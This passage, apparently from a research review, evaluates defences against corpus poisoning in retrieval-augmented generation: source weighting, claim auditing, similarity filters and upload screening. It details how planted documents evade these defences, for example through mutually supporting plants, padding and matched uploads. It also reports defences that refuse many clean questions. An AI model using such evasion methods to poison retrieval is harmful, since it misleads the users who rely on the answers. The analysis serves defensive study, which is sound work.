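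The searching agent in Korn's study did much better than that, but the answers to its questions were in Wikipedia, and it may already have known many of them. Shah and Ozgur used invented facts and discarded questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. Their six models all date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may search more persistently. Still, the result favours designs like that of Zhao and colleagues, where the procedure requires the model to look for the fact that would distinguish between the answers.

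### Judging the source

A reader faced with two contradictory pages would usually ask who published them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to RAG with a system called RA-RAG, which estimates how reliable each source is before any user asks a question.

The system first has the model answer a set of check questions from each source's documents separately. All sources begin with equal weight, and the most common answer to each question wins. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, ignoring questions its documents don't answer. The system converts reliability into a voting weight, repeats the vote with the new weights, and continues until the weights converge. With N sources, a reliability of w gives a weight of N × w − 1.

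In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, the question is when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* came out, and three of six sources give an answer. Two give November 2018, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and one gives November 2017, with a reliability of 0.89. A simple majority vote would return 2018. The formula weights the first two sources at 0.56 and 0.92, a total of 1.48, and the third at 4.34, so RA-RAG returns the correct answer, 2017. A consensus filter that ignored source reliability would have removed the only page with the correct date.

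In a test where seven of nine sources gave false information nine times out of ten, RA-RAG answered 56% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for an equal vote and 20% for RobustRAG. With only one unreliable source, RA-RAG did no better than the equal vote.

This test favors the method, however, because each bad source picked at random from nine wrong answers, so the bad sources often disagreed with one another while the good ones agreed. A real attacker would more likely push a single answer. If seven of nine sources gave the same false replies to the check questions, they would win the opening vote and RA-RAG would rate them the most reliable. An attacker could also tell the truth on the check questions and lie only about the target. Hwang and colleagues concede a related weakness, that a reliable source may suddenly spread falsehoods after someone hacks its account.

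Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on real claims, using Google News to check them. Its verdicts on individual claims were correct 95% and 93% of the time for two politicians, but 80% of the time for an X account that posts breaking news. It also underestimated that account's reliability, at 0.66 instead of 0.74. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to a shortage of other sources on recent events, and they expect the same difficulty with specialised topics. Fresh news and niche pages, which filters may suppress, are therefore also hard to rate fairly with this method.

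A simpler approach scores the type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply a document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight. Peer-reviewed work gets 0.95, government sources 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50 and unknown sources 0.35. A page from an unknown source with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.315. A journal article with a similarity of 0.34 would outrank it if both were among the fifteen closest matches that the system considers.

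In a test on ten health questions and 120 documents, weighting documents by source label raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. It did much less against planted documents. Their share of the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose on two of the ten questions, even though every planted document carried a low-weight label. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that an attacker who can fake the label avoids the penalty. A source label is therefore useful only if the operator assigns it from a record of where the document came from.

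These weights explicitly favour established publishers. An optional feature that updates them after each question makes this worse, because a type of source can't gain weight if its starting weight is too low for its documents to be retrieved. Over ten questions, the weight for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995, while the weights for blogs and unknown sources did not change because none of their documents reached the top five.

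Hwang and colleagues address this problem by measuring a source's accuracy instead of relying on its reputation, which they consider a poor guide to accuracy and no help with obscure sources. But a new source has no measured accuracy either. If it answered none of the check questions, the formula for its reliability divides by zero.

Source weighting like RA-RAG's preserves rare facts better than dissent. RA-RAG goes through its sources from the most to the least reliable and stops when four have given an answer, not counting those that don't have one. If an obscure site is the only one that gives a bridge's load limit, the system should eventually reach it. But the system never reads that site if four well-rated ones have already answered, even if it contradicts them.

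A little evidence compares weighting with filtering when no documents have been poisoned. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores documents for trust and spreads the scores between related documents, using some feedback. On 100 questions for which Google had returned conflicting pages, its method answered 59% correctly, compared with 56% for the consensus filter of Shen and colleagues, 50% for the first stage of TrustRAG, and 48% for ordinary RAG. Weighting beat the better filter by only three questions, and on this small sample neither filter did worse than ordinary RAG, which does no filtering.

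### Limiting what a document can influence

The remaining proposal accepts that planted text will be retrieved and tries to keep it away from the model that writes the answer. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cordon-MAS* that noticing a contradiction doesn't stop a model from acting on the false claim. When they told a model to look for contradictions between documents and ignore anything suspicious, the attack's success rate on two datasets fell only from 34% to 24%. The model still endorsed false claims after noting the contradictions in its reasoning.

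Yu and colleagues treat poisoning as a problem of information flow, and divide the work so that the writer never receives a retrieved document. An extractor reduces the documents to short claims, which strips out persuasive phrasing and any hidden instructions. For example, "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes the three fields "Coltsfoot", "supports" and "sleep". An auditor checks the claims against one another, and a gate classifies the surviving claims as sufficient, insufficient or in conflict. The writer uses the approved claims to write an answer.

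Across five datasets, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on average, compared with 27.5% for ordinary RAG, 26% for TrustRAG and 14.3% for RobustRAG. But on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, they succeeded 2% of the time in one run and 26.5% in another. The extractor produced claims from only 28% of the planted documents that the system retrieved, and Yu and colleagues accept that this may partly reflect failed extraction rather than successful defence.

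The system declined to answer 40% of clean questions, and 60% of the multi-document questions in HotpotQA. Ordinary RAG got many of the refused questions wrong, which limits the harm from refusing them. On the three datasets for which Yu and colleagues report both figures, their system gave a fully correct answer to about 56% of all questions, compared with about 60% for ordinary RAG. Wrong or partly wrong answers fell from about 40% to 12%. The system needs three or four model calls per question and costs 2.8 times as much to run.

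The auditor deletes no documents, but it does discard claims, and it is more likely to reject facts with only one source. It gives each claim a risk score R = I × (1 − S). I is the claim's influence, measured by how much the answer changes without it. S is the claim's support, the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim with a score above 0.65.

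The load limit of the bridge appears only in the maintenance manual, so S is 0 and R equals I. Removing the claim would change the answer completely, so its influence is high and the auditor would probably reject it. If half of the related claims agreed, R could not exceed 0.5 and the claim would be safe. The auditor might accept a lone correction to a wrong opening date. The correction has no support either, but when nine other pages repeat the wrong date, removing it changes the answer little. Because its influence is low, it would reach the gate, which could then report a conflict.

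An attacker can supply the missing support by planting several documents that back one another up. When Yu and colleagues tried this, 70% of the false claims passed the audit. They say that once an attacker controls all the retrieved sources, no check within the collection can distinguish planted agreement from honest agreement. They propose adding outside evidence, such as provenance, verified databases or signed documents, which their design can accommodate. But if the added check is a reputation score, a true claim found only on a new site would fail both that check and the audit.

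## How many legitimate documents the filters remove

Keeping disputed documents and weighing them takes extra computing time, which is justified only if filters remove a lot of legitimate text. Many published evaluations omit the clean removal rate, the share of legitimate documents a filter removes. Of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 didn't report this rate at the threshold in use, and only eight reported it in full.

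Even a published false-removal rate can be uninformative. *RAGShield* (2026), which checks figures in government documents, made no false removals on 100 passages from Natural Questions, but none contained a government figure, so the check never ran. *GuardRAG* (2026) is more useful because it reports both the attack's success rate and the share of retrieved legitimate passages that its filter removes.

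### Ten filters on the same passages

Kumar and Sahaym ran ten filters on the same retrieved passages, so that differences in the results would come from the filters. They used four collections of about 21,000 to 34,000 documents each: general text for Natural Questions, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. For each collection, they wrote five PoisonedRAG passages into the documents for each of 40 questions, then retrieved ten passages per question. Three of the filters were versions of their own scorer, which they don't propose as a defence. The other seven reproduce published methods, each using the threshold set by its own rule.

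| Filter | General | Medical | Financial | Legal | Average clean removal | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.3% | 65% |
| Near-duplicates | 0.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% | 3.9% | 58% |
| RAGDefender | 2.5% | 5.5% | 11.9% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 12% |
| Filter of Cheng and colleagues | 6.5% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% | 10% |
| DRS (unusual shifts in embeddings) | 15.4% | 3.5% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |
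| TrustRAG, first stage | 14.9% | 1.4% | 66.5% | 14.7% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| Contradiction filter, after Shen and colleagues | 45.8% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 92% |

The first four columns of figures give clean removal rates. The two averages weight the collections equally.

The perplexity and near-duplicate filters at the top of the table remove few legitimate passages, but they also miss most of the planted ones. RAGDefender has the best balance, removing about one legitimate passage in 18 and missing one planted passage in nine.

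TrustRAG's first stage caught almost all the poisoned passages in every collection, but it also removed legitimate passages, from 1.4% of them on medical text to 66.5% on financial text. Kumar and Sahaym call a filter that reaches a zero miss rate by removing more than half of the legitimate text "a closed door". They don't explain the financial figure. Repetition in the financial reports is a plausible cause, because the other two filters that look for similar passages, RAGDefender and the near-duplicate filter, also removed more from that collection than from any other. Two quarterly reports from one company can share most of their wording but contain different profit figures.

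The contradiction filter did worst. On medical text it missed every planted passage and removed 18.5% of the legitimate ones. The test was unfair, though, because the filter of Shen and colleagues relies on planted passages being a minority, and here they were five of the ten. The reproduction also seems to compare the passages themselves using a small model, whereas the original compares a language model's answers. The 42% therefore shows the risk of using a consensus filter where an attacker can supply half of the retrieved passages, but it is a poor estimate of what the filter would remove in ordinary use.

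The share of legitimate documents a filter removes isn't always the share its operator chose. The filter of Cheng and colleagues had a target of at most 10% and removed 9.8%, but DRS had a target of 1% and removed 10.3%. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym fitted DRS to only 199 legitimate documents, fewer than the 384 numbers in each embedding, and it removed 94.5% of the legitimate medical passages. With the larger sample that the published procedure specifies, it removed 3.5%. They describe the first result as their own mistake, but an operator with a small collection could easily make the same one.

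### How far these rates can be trusted

With forty questions and ten retrieved passages for each, the study had only 400 passages per collection. Planted passages made up 9% to 75% of the retrieved text, depending on the collection and attack, so some of the rates may be based on only about a hundred legitimate passages. Kumar and Sahaym used one retriever, and their collections are small for this field, where millions of documents are common. They wrote most of the poison themselves from published templates, and they tested five of the seven published filters only as reproductions.

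The developers' released code for TrustRAG's first stage and for RAGDefender was also run on the original PoisonedRAG passages. Given five legitimate and five planted passages per question, TrustRAG's first stage removed 12.2% of the legitimate ones and RAGDefender removed 5.2%. TrustRAG's figure is close to the 14.9% from the reproduction, and RAGDefender's is about twice the reproduction's 2.5%.

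They then ran the code on the five passages that the retriever ranked highest, as the developers' own tests do. On 86 of 100 questions, all five were planted. TrustRAG left the model with no documents on 84 of the 100. Where all five passages were planted, the filter had no legitimate text to remove, because the planted passages had already displaced the legitimate ones during retrieval. The result still matters because a removal rate doesn't show how often the model is left with no documents.

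This test also shows that some published removal rates are based on very few legitimate passages. The 100 questions had 500 slots for retrieved passages, and planted passages filled 479 of them. RAGDefender's clean removal rate of 23.8% therefore means that it removed five of 21 legitimate passages, and TrustRAG's 9.5% means that it removed two. Kumar and Sahaym give an uncertainty range of 6% to 43% for RAGDefender's rate. When they deleted the copy of the question that PoisonedRAG puts at the front of each planted passage, fewer planted passages reached the top five and about 260 legitimate ones did. RAGDefender removed 24.6% of those, which is firmer evidence that it removes a larger share of legitimate passages when the system retrieves five passages than when it retrieves ten.

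Clean removal also depends on what the attacker writes. Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted medical passages with sentences from legitimate documents until they were as long as ordinary ones. RAGDefender's clean removal rate rose from 5.5% to 59.9%, and it still missed 40.5% of the poison. In another test on general text, they edited real passages to contain the false answer, then swapped words until the passages got past their own scorer. They never tuned this text against TrustRAG or RAGDefender, but TrustRAG's clean removal rate rose from 19.8% to 48.7% and RAGDefender's from 4.0% to 23.9%. TrustRAG still caught 93% of the planted passages. A likely reason for the higher clean removal is that planted text built from real passages resembles nearby legitimate documents, so a filter that removes groups removes some of those too.

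An attacker could use a filter that groups passages by similarity to block honest documents without altering them. Kumar and Sahaym list blocking honest documents among an attacker's possible goals.

### Screening a whole collection

Some filters clean the collection before anyone asks a question. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on six collections, three of them much larger than Kumar and Sahaym's. The filter links each document to its ten nearest neighbours and keeps only the unusually strong links. It then removes every group of three or more documents that are all still linked to one another.

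CleanBase removed 1.9% of legitimate documents on average, ranging from about 0.1% on SciFact to 4.0% on HotpotQA. PromptGuard, which checks documents one at a time for malicious instructions, removed 27.9% on average and 57.5% on HotpotQA. CleanBase's low rate depends on the step that discards weak links. When Jin and colleagues skipped that step, the filter removed 99.5% of the legitimate documents in the Natural Questions collection.

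Even a filter with a low error rate can remove many legitimate documents from a large collection. Natural Questions has 2.68 million documents, so a filter that wrongly removes 1.8% of them discards about 48,000 before anyone asks a question.

*Illustration (a): rare poison.* In the earlier example, one passage in 1,000 is poisoned and the filter catches 90% of the poison. If the filter removed only 1% of legitimate passages instead of 5%, it would still remove 9,990 legitimate passages and 900 poisoned ones from a million, or about eleven to one. To remove equal numbers of each, it would have to remove only about 0.09% of legitimate passages.

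The imbalance was greater in an actual test than in the illustration. In the PoisonedRAG test on Natural Questions, with five planted documents for each of 100 questions, CleanBase caught about 450 of the 500. It therefore removed more than 100 legitimate documents for each planted one. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) acknowledges the same problem for a filter that works on retrieved passages. The filter's fixed thresholds can produce more false alerts as the system retrieves more documents, because words then have more chances to recur by accident.

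Removing eleven or even a hundred legitimate documents for each planted one may be acceptable if a planted answer does enough harm and the removed documents have substitutes. Jin and colleagues argue that substitutes exist because legitimate documents in these collections overlap heavily. CleanBase removes only documents that closely resemble at least two others, but similar documents can still contain different information. If a highway agency publishes a page for each of its bridges, using one template and changing only the name and the load limit, the pages could easily form a group that the filter removes, even though each is the only source for its own bridge.

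### When a good match counts as a warning sign

A filter can also reject legitimate documents because they closely match the user's question. PoisonedRAG copies the question into the planted passage, so one obvious defence is to reject documents that contain too many of the question's words. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how this defence affects ordinary search results. Their rule calculates the share of the question's words that appear in a document, giving rare words more weight, and rejects the document if that share reaches a threshold. It checks the 50 best candidates in order until ten have passed.

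They scored the results with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which measures ranking quality from 0 to 1. Each relevant document in the top ten adds its relevance divided by log₂(i + 1), where i is its rank, so documents further down the list count for less. The score is this total divided by the highest total possible for that question. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.63 when second, 0.5 when third and 0 when it is missing from the top ten.

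The test used 300 questions from SciFact and 323 from NFCorpus, a set of health and nutrition documents. The figures below are for a retriever that combines word matching with a simple measure of meaning.

| Condition | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 0.465 | 0.267 |
| Five planted documents, no filter | 0.183 | 0.160 |
| No attack, threshold 0.95 | 0.440 | 0.134 |
| Five planted documents, threshold 0.95 | 0.440 | 0.138 |
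| No attack, threshold 0.40 | 0.082 | 0.065 |

On SciFact, a filter with a threshold of 0.95 removes every planted document that copies the full question, restores most of the ranking quality lost to the attack, and lowers quality only a little when there is no attack. On NFCorpus, the same filter halves ranking quality when there is no attack. With five planted documents per question, it removes all of them, but ranking quality is still slightly lower than with no filter (0.138 compared with 0.160), so the filter's effect on legitimate documents harmed the ranking more than the attack did.

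Question length probably explains most of the difference. After removing common words, Sung and colleagues counted 8.3 usable words per question on SciFact and 2.5 on NFCorpus. A page that answers an eight-word question well may contain five or six of the words and pass. If someone searches for "bridge load", nearly every useful page contains both words, scores 100% and fails, while a page that mentions bridges but not loads passes.

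When the planted documents were better disguised, containing only four of the question's words, the 0.95 threshold still let them into the top ten for 78% of SciFact questions and 22% of NFCorpus questions. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 reduced these rates to 5.3% and 0.3% but ruined the clean results on both collections. Sung and colleagues found no setting that worked well on both.

The study covers only retrieval, so it doesn't show how many answers changed, and Sung and colleagues point out that they matched the rule to the attack. However, some proposed defences use related rules. *ShieldRAG* removes documents with too little word overlap as well as those with too much. In tests with planted documents, using both cuts gave accuracy six to seven points higher than using either alone. Those tests don't show how the double cut affects short questions when nobody has planted any documents.

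### Which documents make up the losses

None of these studies reports removal separately for rare documents, new documents or minority views, and an average removal rate can hide a severe loss in one of these groups. Kumar and Sahaym break their results down by subject, and Jin and colleagues by collection, but neither breakdown shows whether the removed documents were the only ones with a particular fact. Kumar and Sahaym planned a test on legitimate updates but dropped it for lack of computing time.

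A filter that removes few legitimate documents overall can still remove a large share of the rare ones. Suppose a collection of 100,000 legitimate documents contains 2,000 rare ones (2%), and a filter removes 1,000 documents, half of them rare. The filter removes 1% of the whole collection, but 25% of the rare documents and about 0.5% of the others. In general, a group's loss rate is the overall rate multiplied by the group's share of the removals and divided by its share of the collection, which here is 1% × 50% ÷ 2% = 25%. An evaluation that reported only the overall rate would not show this difference.

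The share of one half is invented, but measurements from a neighbouring field show differences of this size. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters pairs of images and captions before a model trains on them. One test mixed equal amounts of data from several sources and contained no poison, so every removal was a mistake. The filter removed 5.7% of the examples from one source and 41.4% of those from another, a dataset called CC3M. When the filter ran on CC3M alone, it removed only 5%. So how much a source loses can depend heavily on the data it is mixed with.

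Even within CC3M, the 5% removal rate was an average over very different groups. The filter ranks examples on six measures of how suspicious they look, and it removed 43% of those in the top tenth on at least three measures. A low overall rate evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate for examples that look odd for innocent reasons. However, the pattern did not hold everywhere, and these results are for training images rather than retrieved documents.

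Researchers could get part of the missing breakdown from existing test sets. The collections that Jin and colleagues used already mark which documents support the answer to each question, so researchers could count how often a filter removes the only supporting document. The count would be approximate because, as Sung and colleagues warn about such labels, nobody has marked every relevant document, and an unmarked one may support the same answer. Researchers would also need reliable dates to identify new documents, and someone to judge which documents express minority views.

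### From missing passages to missing answers

Removing a document affects the user only if the answer is lost with it, and how often that happens depends heavily on how many other documents contain the same answer.

If any one supporting passage is enough to produce an answer, and a filter removes each passage independently with a probability of 0.2, an answer with one passage is lost 20% of the time and an answer with three is lost 0.8% of the time. This removal rate is twice the one in the earlier calculation, and it makes losing an answer with three passages eight times as likely.

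If TrustRAG's first stage removed each passage independently at its average rate of 24.4%, an answer found in three passages would disappear about 1.5% of the time. At the 66.5% rate measured on financial text, it would disappear 29% of the time, more often than an answer found in only one passage would at the average rate. Both figures are optimistic for a filter that removes similar passages in groups.

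Jin and colleagues measured this more directly by counting how often, on questions that nobody had attacked, the retrieved set still contained at least one document known to support the answer. On average, it did for 66.0% of questions without a defence and 55.4% with TrustRAG. The loss was zero on SciFact and almost nothing on FiQA, a dataset of financial questions, but large on Natural Questions (from 52.2% to 39.4%) and HotpotQA (from 81.0% to 60.4%). On those last two sets, about a quarter of the questions that had a supporting document no longer had one.

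This loss is much bigger than the small drops in clean accuracy that TrustRAG reports for its first stage. The set-ups differ, but the models' memory of the answers probably explains part of the gap.

With CleanBase, the share of questions with a supporting document fell only from 66.0% to 65.7%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, but the low removal rate would explain much of it even without redundancy. On Natural Questions, about 261 of the 500 test questions had a supporting document before filtering. Removing 1.8% of documents at random would affect only about five of those questions, even if no document had a substitute.

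Jin and colleagues saw the weakness of this test and added a harder one. They took 500 legitimate documents that at least one of three filters had wrongly removed, and had a language model write a question from each. On these questions, accuracy fell by about 10% under both TrustRAG and PromptGuard. This is the right kind of test because it starts from the removed documents. However, it probably provides little information about CleanBase, because the sample came from the combined removals of all three filters, and on Natural Questions PromptGuard removed about twenty times as many legitimate documents as CleanBase did. If the researchers sampled uniformly from that pool, few of the 500 were documents that CleanBase had removed. The accuracy measure is also rather lenient. It is based on how similar an answer is to a reference answer in embedding space, so a wrong date in an otherwise matching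 sentence may lower the score very little.

### Correct answers, vague answers and no answer

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, followed individual questions through a system with and without a defence. They adapted RobustRAG's keyword version and the full TrustRAG to a common set-up, so the results may differ from those of the original systems. For comparison, they added a defence that removes nothing and only tells the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. They tested each defence on 200 clean questions from HotpotQA and 200 from Natural Questions. A second model judged whether each answer was correct, incorrect or too uncertain to call.

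Without a defence, the judge marked 87 answers correct on HotpotQA and 92 on Natural Questions. The table shows what became of them.

| Defence | HotpotQA: lost / kept / unclear | Natural Questions: lost / kept / unclear |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 5 / 59 / 23 | 17 / 56 / 19 |
| Cautious instruction only | 5 / 65 / 17 | 13 / 70 / 9 |
| TrustRAG | 5 / 20 / 62 | 4 / 23 / 65 |

TrustRAG appears to lose the fewest correct answers on Natural Questions, but the judge couldn't classify most of its replies. TrustRAG lost 4% of the correct answers if all the unclassified replies were right, and 75% if they were all wrong. Dahal and Xiong therefore leave open whether it preserves the quality of clean answers. Checking for an exact match with a short reference answer doesn't help either, because TrustRAG tends to write long explanations, with a median of about 170 words. Human reviewers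 agreed with the judge on correctness in only 50 of the 68 cases where the judge gave a definite verdict.

The cautious instruction removed no documents, but it still lost 13 correct answers on Natural Questions, nearly as many as RobustRAG lost. Some answers change simply because the model receives different instructions, so a drop in clean accuracy does not by itself measure how much useful text a defence discarded.

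Abstention is another drawback that attack success rates don't show. On one set of 200 clean questions, the RobustRAG adaptation abstained on 86 before the step that combines the answers. A system that declines to answer can't give the attacker's answer, so each refusal improves its security score. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), which studies a system that answers questions about building rules, therefore recommends reporting attack success together with the share of questions answered and the accuracy on clean ones.

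A defence can produce the attacker's answer where the undefended system had avoided it. In a test of TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one planted passage per question, a text search for the attacker's answer in 100 replies suggested that the defence had prevented 20 attacks and introduced 20 new ones. Dahal and Xiong read the replies and confirmed 16 of the preventions and six of the introductions. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the model had mentioned the false answer while doubting or rejecting it. The researchers don't trace the six cases to particular removals, but the filter may have discarded honest passages and kept the planted one, which would then have made up a larger share of what the model read.

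## Whether text alone can separate a niche upload from an attack

A better filter might stop just as much poison while removing fewer legitimate documents. *Coverage Is Not Containment* proves a limit on this improvement for filters that screen uploads using only the uploads' embeddings and a fixed set of reference questions. How much the limit matters depends on whether honest niche uploads actually resemble attacks when judged by that information alone.

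### A filter that stops popular pages

The argument grew out of a filter that the same two researchers had designed in *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026). The filter is meant to stop single planted documents that a retriever returns for many unrelated questions. It keeps 5,571 reference questions and counts how many of them would have a new document in their top ten results. An ordinary page on one subject would appear in the top ten for very few of them. The filter holds a document for review if the count is too high, which in the main test meant about four questions.

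Pathak and Sharma chose that threshold to flag 1% of ordinary documents. It caught every planted document in the main test and flagged 1.2% of a random sample of legitimate ones. But it also flagged 862 of the 1,000 legitimate documents retrieved for the most questions. A 1.2% rate across the collection's 100,000 documents means about 1,200 flagged, and roughly seven in ten of those would be these popular pages. They concede that the count can't distinguish a popular page from a planted one.

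Niche pages pass this filter easily because few questions retrieve them. A coordinated attack exploits this with several documents, each close to one target question and otherwise unremarkable. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, ten such documents filled almost all ten places in the retrieved set, and the filter admitted nearly all of the documents. When the researchers wrote them as ordinary prose and Qwen2.5-7B answered from them, the model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions.

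The researchers then added two checks on whole batches of uploads. One flags batches whose documents are too similar, and the other flags those whose documents match the same reference questions. An attacker who adapted to both still held 4.5 of the ten places on average. Stricter settings helped only once they flagged every honest upload on a single topic.

### A ceiling on what a filter can catch

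The proof covers all upload filters of this kind. Let A be the distribution of planted batches and B the distribution of honest ones. Recall is the share of planted batches that a filter flags, and the false-positive rate here counts honest batches instead of single documents. Then

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B assign to the same event. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. "The filter flags the batch" is one such event, so the two rates can't differ by more than TV.

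A filter that flags 1% of honest batches can catch at most 6% of attacks if the distance is 0.05. If the distance is 0.9, the limit is 91%, which hardly restricts the filter.

The ceiling can also be well above what a filter achieves. Suppose a filter can detect only whether a batch is tightly, moderately or loosely grouped. Among planted batches, 30% are tight, 50% moderate and 20% loose, while among honest ones the shares are 25%, 52% and 23%. The distance is 0.05, the difference for tight batches. Flagging every tight batch catches 30% of attacks but blocks 25% of honest uploads. To block only 1% of honest uploads, the filter can flag only one in 25 tight batches, which catches 1.2% of attacks.

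The inequality is a standard fact about statistical tests and holds whatever information a filter uses. Its importance for poisoning depends on whether an attacker can bring the distance close to zero, which only measurement can show.

### The test with matched uploads

To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on thousands of planted and honest batches. They gave it every measure they thought an upload filter could compute, such as how similar the documents were to one another and how close they were to the reference questions. They report its AUC, the probability that it rates a random planted batch as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

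The classifier scored 1.00 when the honest batches were real topics from the collection, including niche topics that the reference questions covered thinly. It scored 0.46 when the honest batches occupied the same kind of position in embedding space as the attack. With a threshold set to flag 1% of a mixed stream of honest uploads that included these matched ones, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the matched uploads.

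However, a classifier's failure doesn't show that the distance between the two distributions is near zero, because the classifier may have used the wrong measures or had too little data. A classifier that succeeds does prove that the distributions differ by at least a certain amount. The paper therefore should not treat its classifier as an upper limit on what any upload filter could do, since it sets only a lower limit. A model trained on the raw embeddings might find a difference that the chosen measures missed.

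A more serious problem is that the matched uploads were artificial. The researchers took the embeddings of real single-topic batches and moved them to positions that the original filter would admit. They assert that someone uploading niche content would produce such batches, but they don't present any real ones. The niche topics they left in their natural positions were perfectly separable from the attack. For those topics the distance is close to 1, and the ceiling protects the attacker very little. The result therefore applies to real niche pages only if they occupy positions like the artificial ones.

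The paper's replications don't settle whether text alone can separate a niche upload from an attack, because they used the two simpler batch checks and not the trained classifier. Against those checks, the attack kept between 7.6 and 9.3 of the ten places on a second collection and with five embedding models. But on topics in their natural positions, the classifier succeeded where the simpler checks had failed, so the replications mainly show that the simpler checks are weak.

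### How the mix of uploads changes the result

The 4.2% also depends on how common the matched uploads are. Suppose the classifier never flags a naturally positioned upload and can't distinguish a matched one from an attack. If matched uploads make up a share w of all honest uploads, an overall false-positive rate of 1% allows the classifier to flag 1% ÷ w of the matched uploads, and so the same share of attacks.

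| Matched uploads as a share of honest uploads | Attacks caught | Matched uploads blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% or less | 100% | 100% |

The first row is close to the measured figures, which suggests that about a quarter of the honest batches in the test were matched uploads. A collection that receives very few matched uploads could stop nearly every attack at a false-positive rate of 1% or less, but only by blocking every one of them.

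New subjects are probably more at risk than old obscure ones. The reference questions came from existing questions and the centres of existing topics, so they cover new subjects poorly. The first pages about a newly identified disease might therefore occupy positions like the matched ones, while old pages about a rare disease might not. Researchers could test this inference by running the classifier on real uploads that introduced a subject to a collection.

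### The same assumption at question time

A filter that runs after a user asks a question can compare the retrieved passages with one another. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence of this kind with a mathematical guarantee. In its standard setting, the defence retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and represents each group as a point in embedding space. It then finds the smallest ball that is centred on one of these points and contains more than half of them. The model answers from a weighted average of the three passages in the group at the ball's centre.

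If one of the eight passages is planted, 35 of the 56 groups don't contain it, so most groups are clean. If two are planted, only 20 groups are clean. Tan and colleagues describe their main test as 20% poisoning, rounded down, which means one passage in eight. On Natural Questions, the attack's success rate against Mistral-7B fell from 46% to 1%, and accuracy on clean questions hardly changed (61% to 60%). With Vicuna-7B, another small model, clean accuracy fell from 67% to 53%.

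Even when most groups are clean, the central one could contain the planted passage. The appendix therefore adds a separability condition. Most clean groups must lie inside some ball, and every group with a planted passage must lie outside it by a margin. Tan and colleagues write that if the margin is zero, no geometric method of this kind can guarantee a clean choice.

This doesn't fit well with the main text, where they say they don't assume strict separability and that their certification holds even when embeddings are very close. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different guarantees. Counting groups can limit how far planted passages move the result, but guaranteeing that the chosen group contains no poison requires separability. The limit on movement is also loose: for Mistral-7B on MS MARCO under the PoisonedRAG attack, it was 1.37 radians, or about 78 degrees, while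 two unrelated vectors are 90 degrees apart.

A sole-support document, like a lone planted passage, is missing from 35 of the 56 groups. If its specialist wording sets it apart from the other seven passages, the program will probably choose a group without it, so an honest document can meet the separability condition for poison.

### What reading the words adds

The tests of upload filters above concern embeddings, but a filter can also use the text itself. The extra information can't make niche uploads and attacks harder to tell apart, so such a filter can in principle do at least as well. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* proposes looking at the probability of individual words for this reason.

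In the coordinated attack, the perplexity filter flagged none of the planted documents written as ordinary prose. Their median perplexity was 33, compared with 41 for normal text in the collection. But their false claim was a meaningless code that the researchers could easily find in the answers. A filter that checked whether the text made sense might have caught it, so this test doesn't show that a careful reader would be fooled.

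In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a content check on real posts from online discussion groups. The check measures how much the two halves of a post repeat each other and how far the post lies from its ten nearest neighbours. The researchers tuned it on one kind of attack, and it caught 125 of 128 new examples of that kind. It caught only 4 of 64 attacks (6%) of another kind, in which the planted text had a natural-looking ending, but refused 65 of 320 clean posts (about 20%).

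Standard test sets may make text filters look better than they are. Every planted passage that Kumar and Sahaym generated from published templates contained the target question word for word, as PoisonedRAG's own passages do. One released set from another attack lacked this clue, but none of its passages had a length typical of the collection. A filter can score well on such data by using clues that a real attacker might not leave.

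How well a detector works also depends on the subject of the collection. *Semantic Chameleon* tested detectors on Wikipedia articles and on a question-and-answer site about computer security. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most of the poison and most of what it flags is poison. A detector that looked for rare words scored 0.40 on Wikipedia and 0.01 on the security site. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" stand out in an encyclopedia but are common on a security site. The comparison used only nine attacks per collection, and the paper calls it exploratory. Still, the detector did worse on the kind of collection where niche pages are most common.

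### Watching which questions retrieve a document

*Coverage Is Not Containment* proposes a way around its own limit: waiting to see how much demand there is for the new documents. Its detector combines recency, the share of a question's top ten documents that entered the collection recently, with demand, the number of different questions that retrieve the same group of new documents. An honest upload on a new subject should be retrieved for many questions about that subject, while a planted group should appear only for the question it targets.

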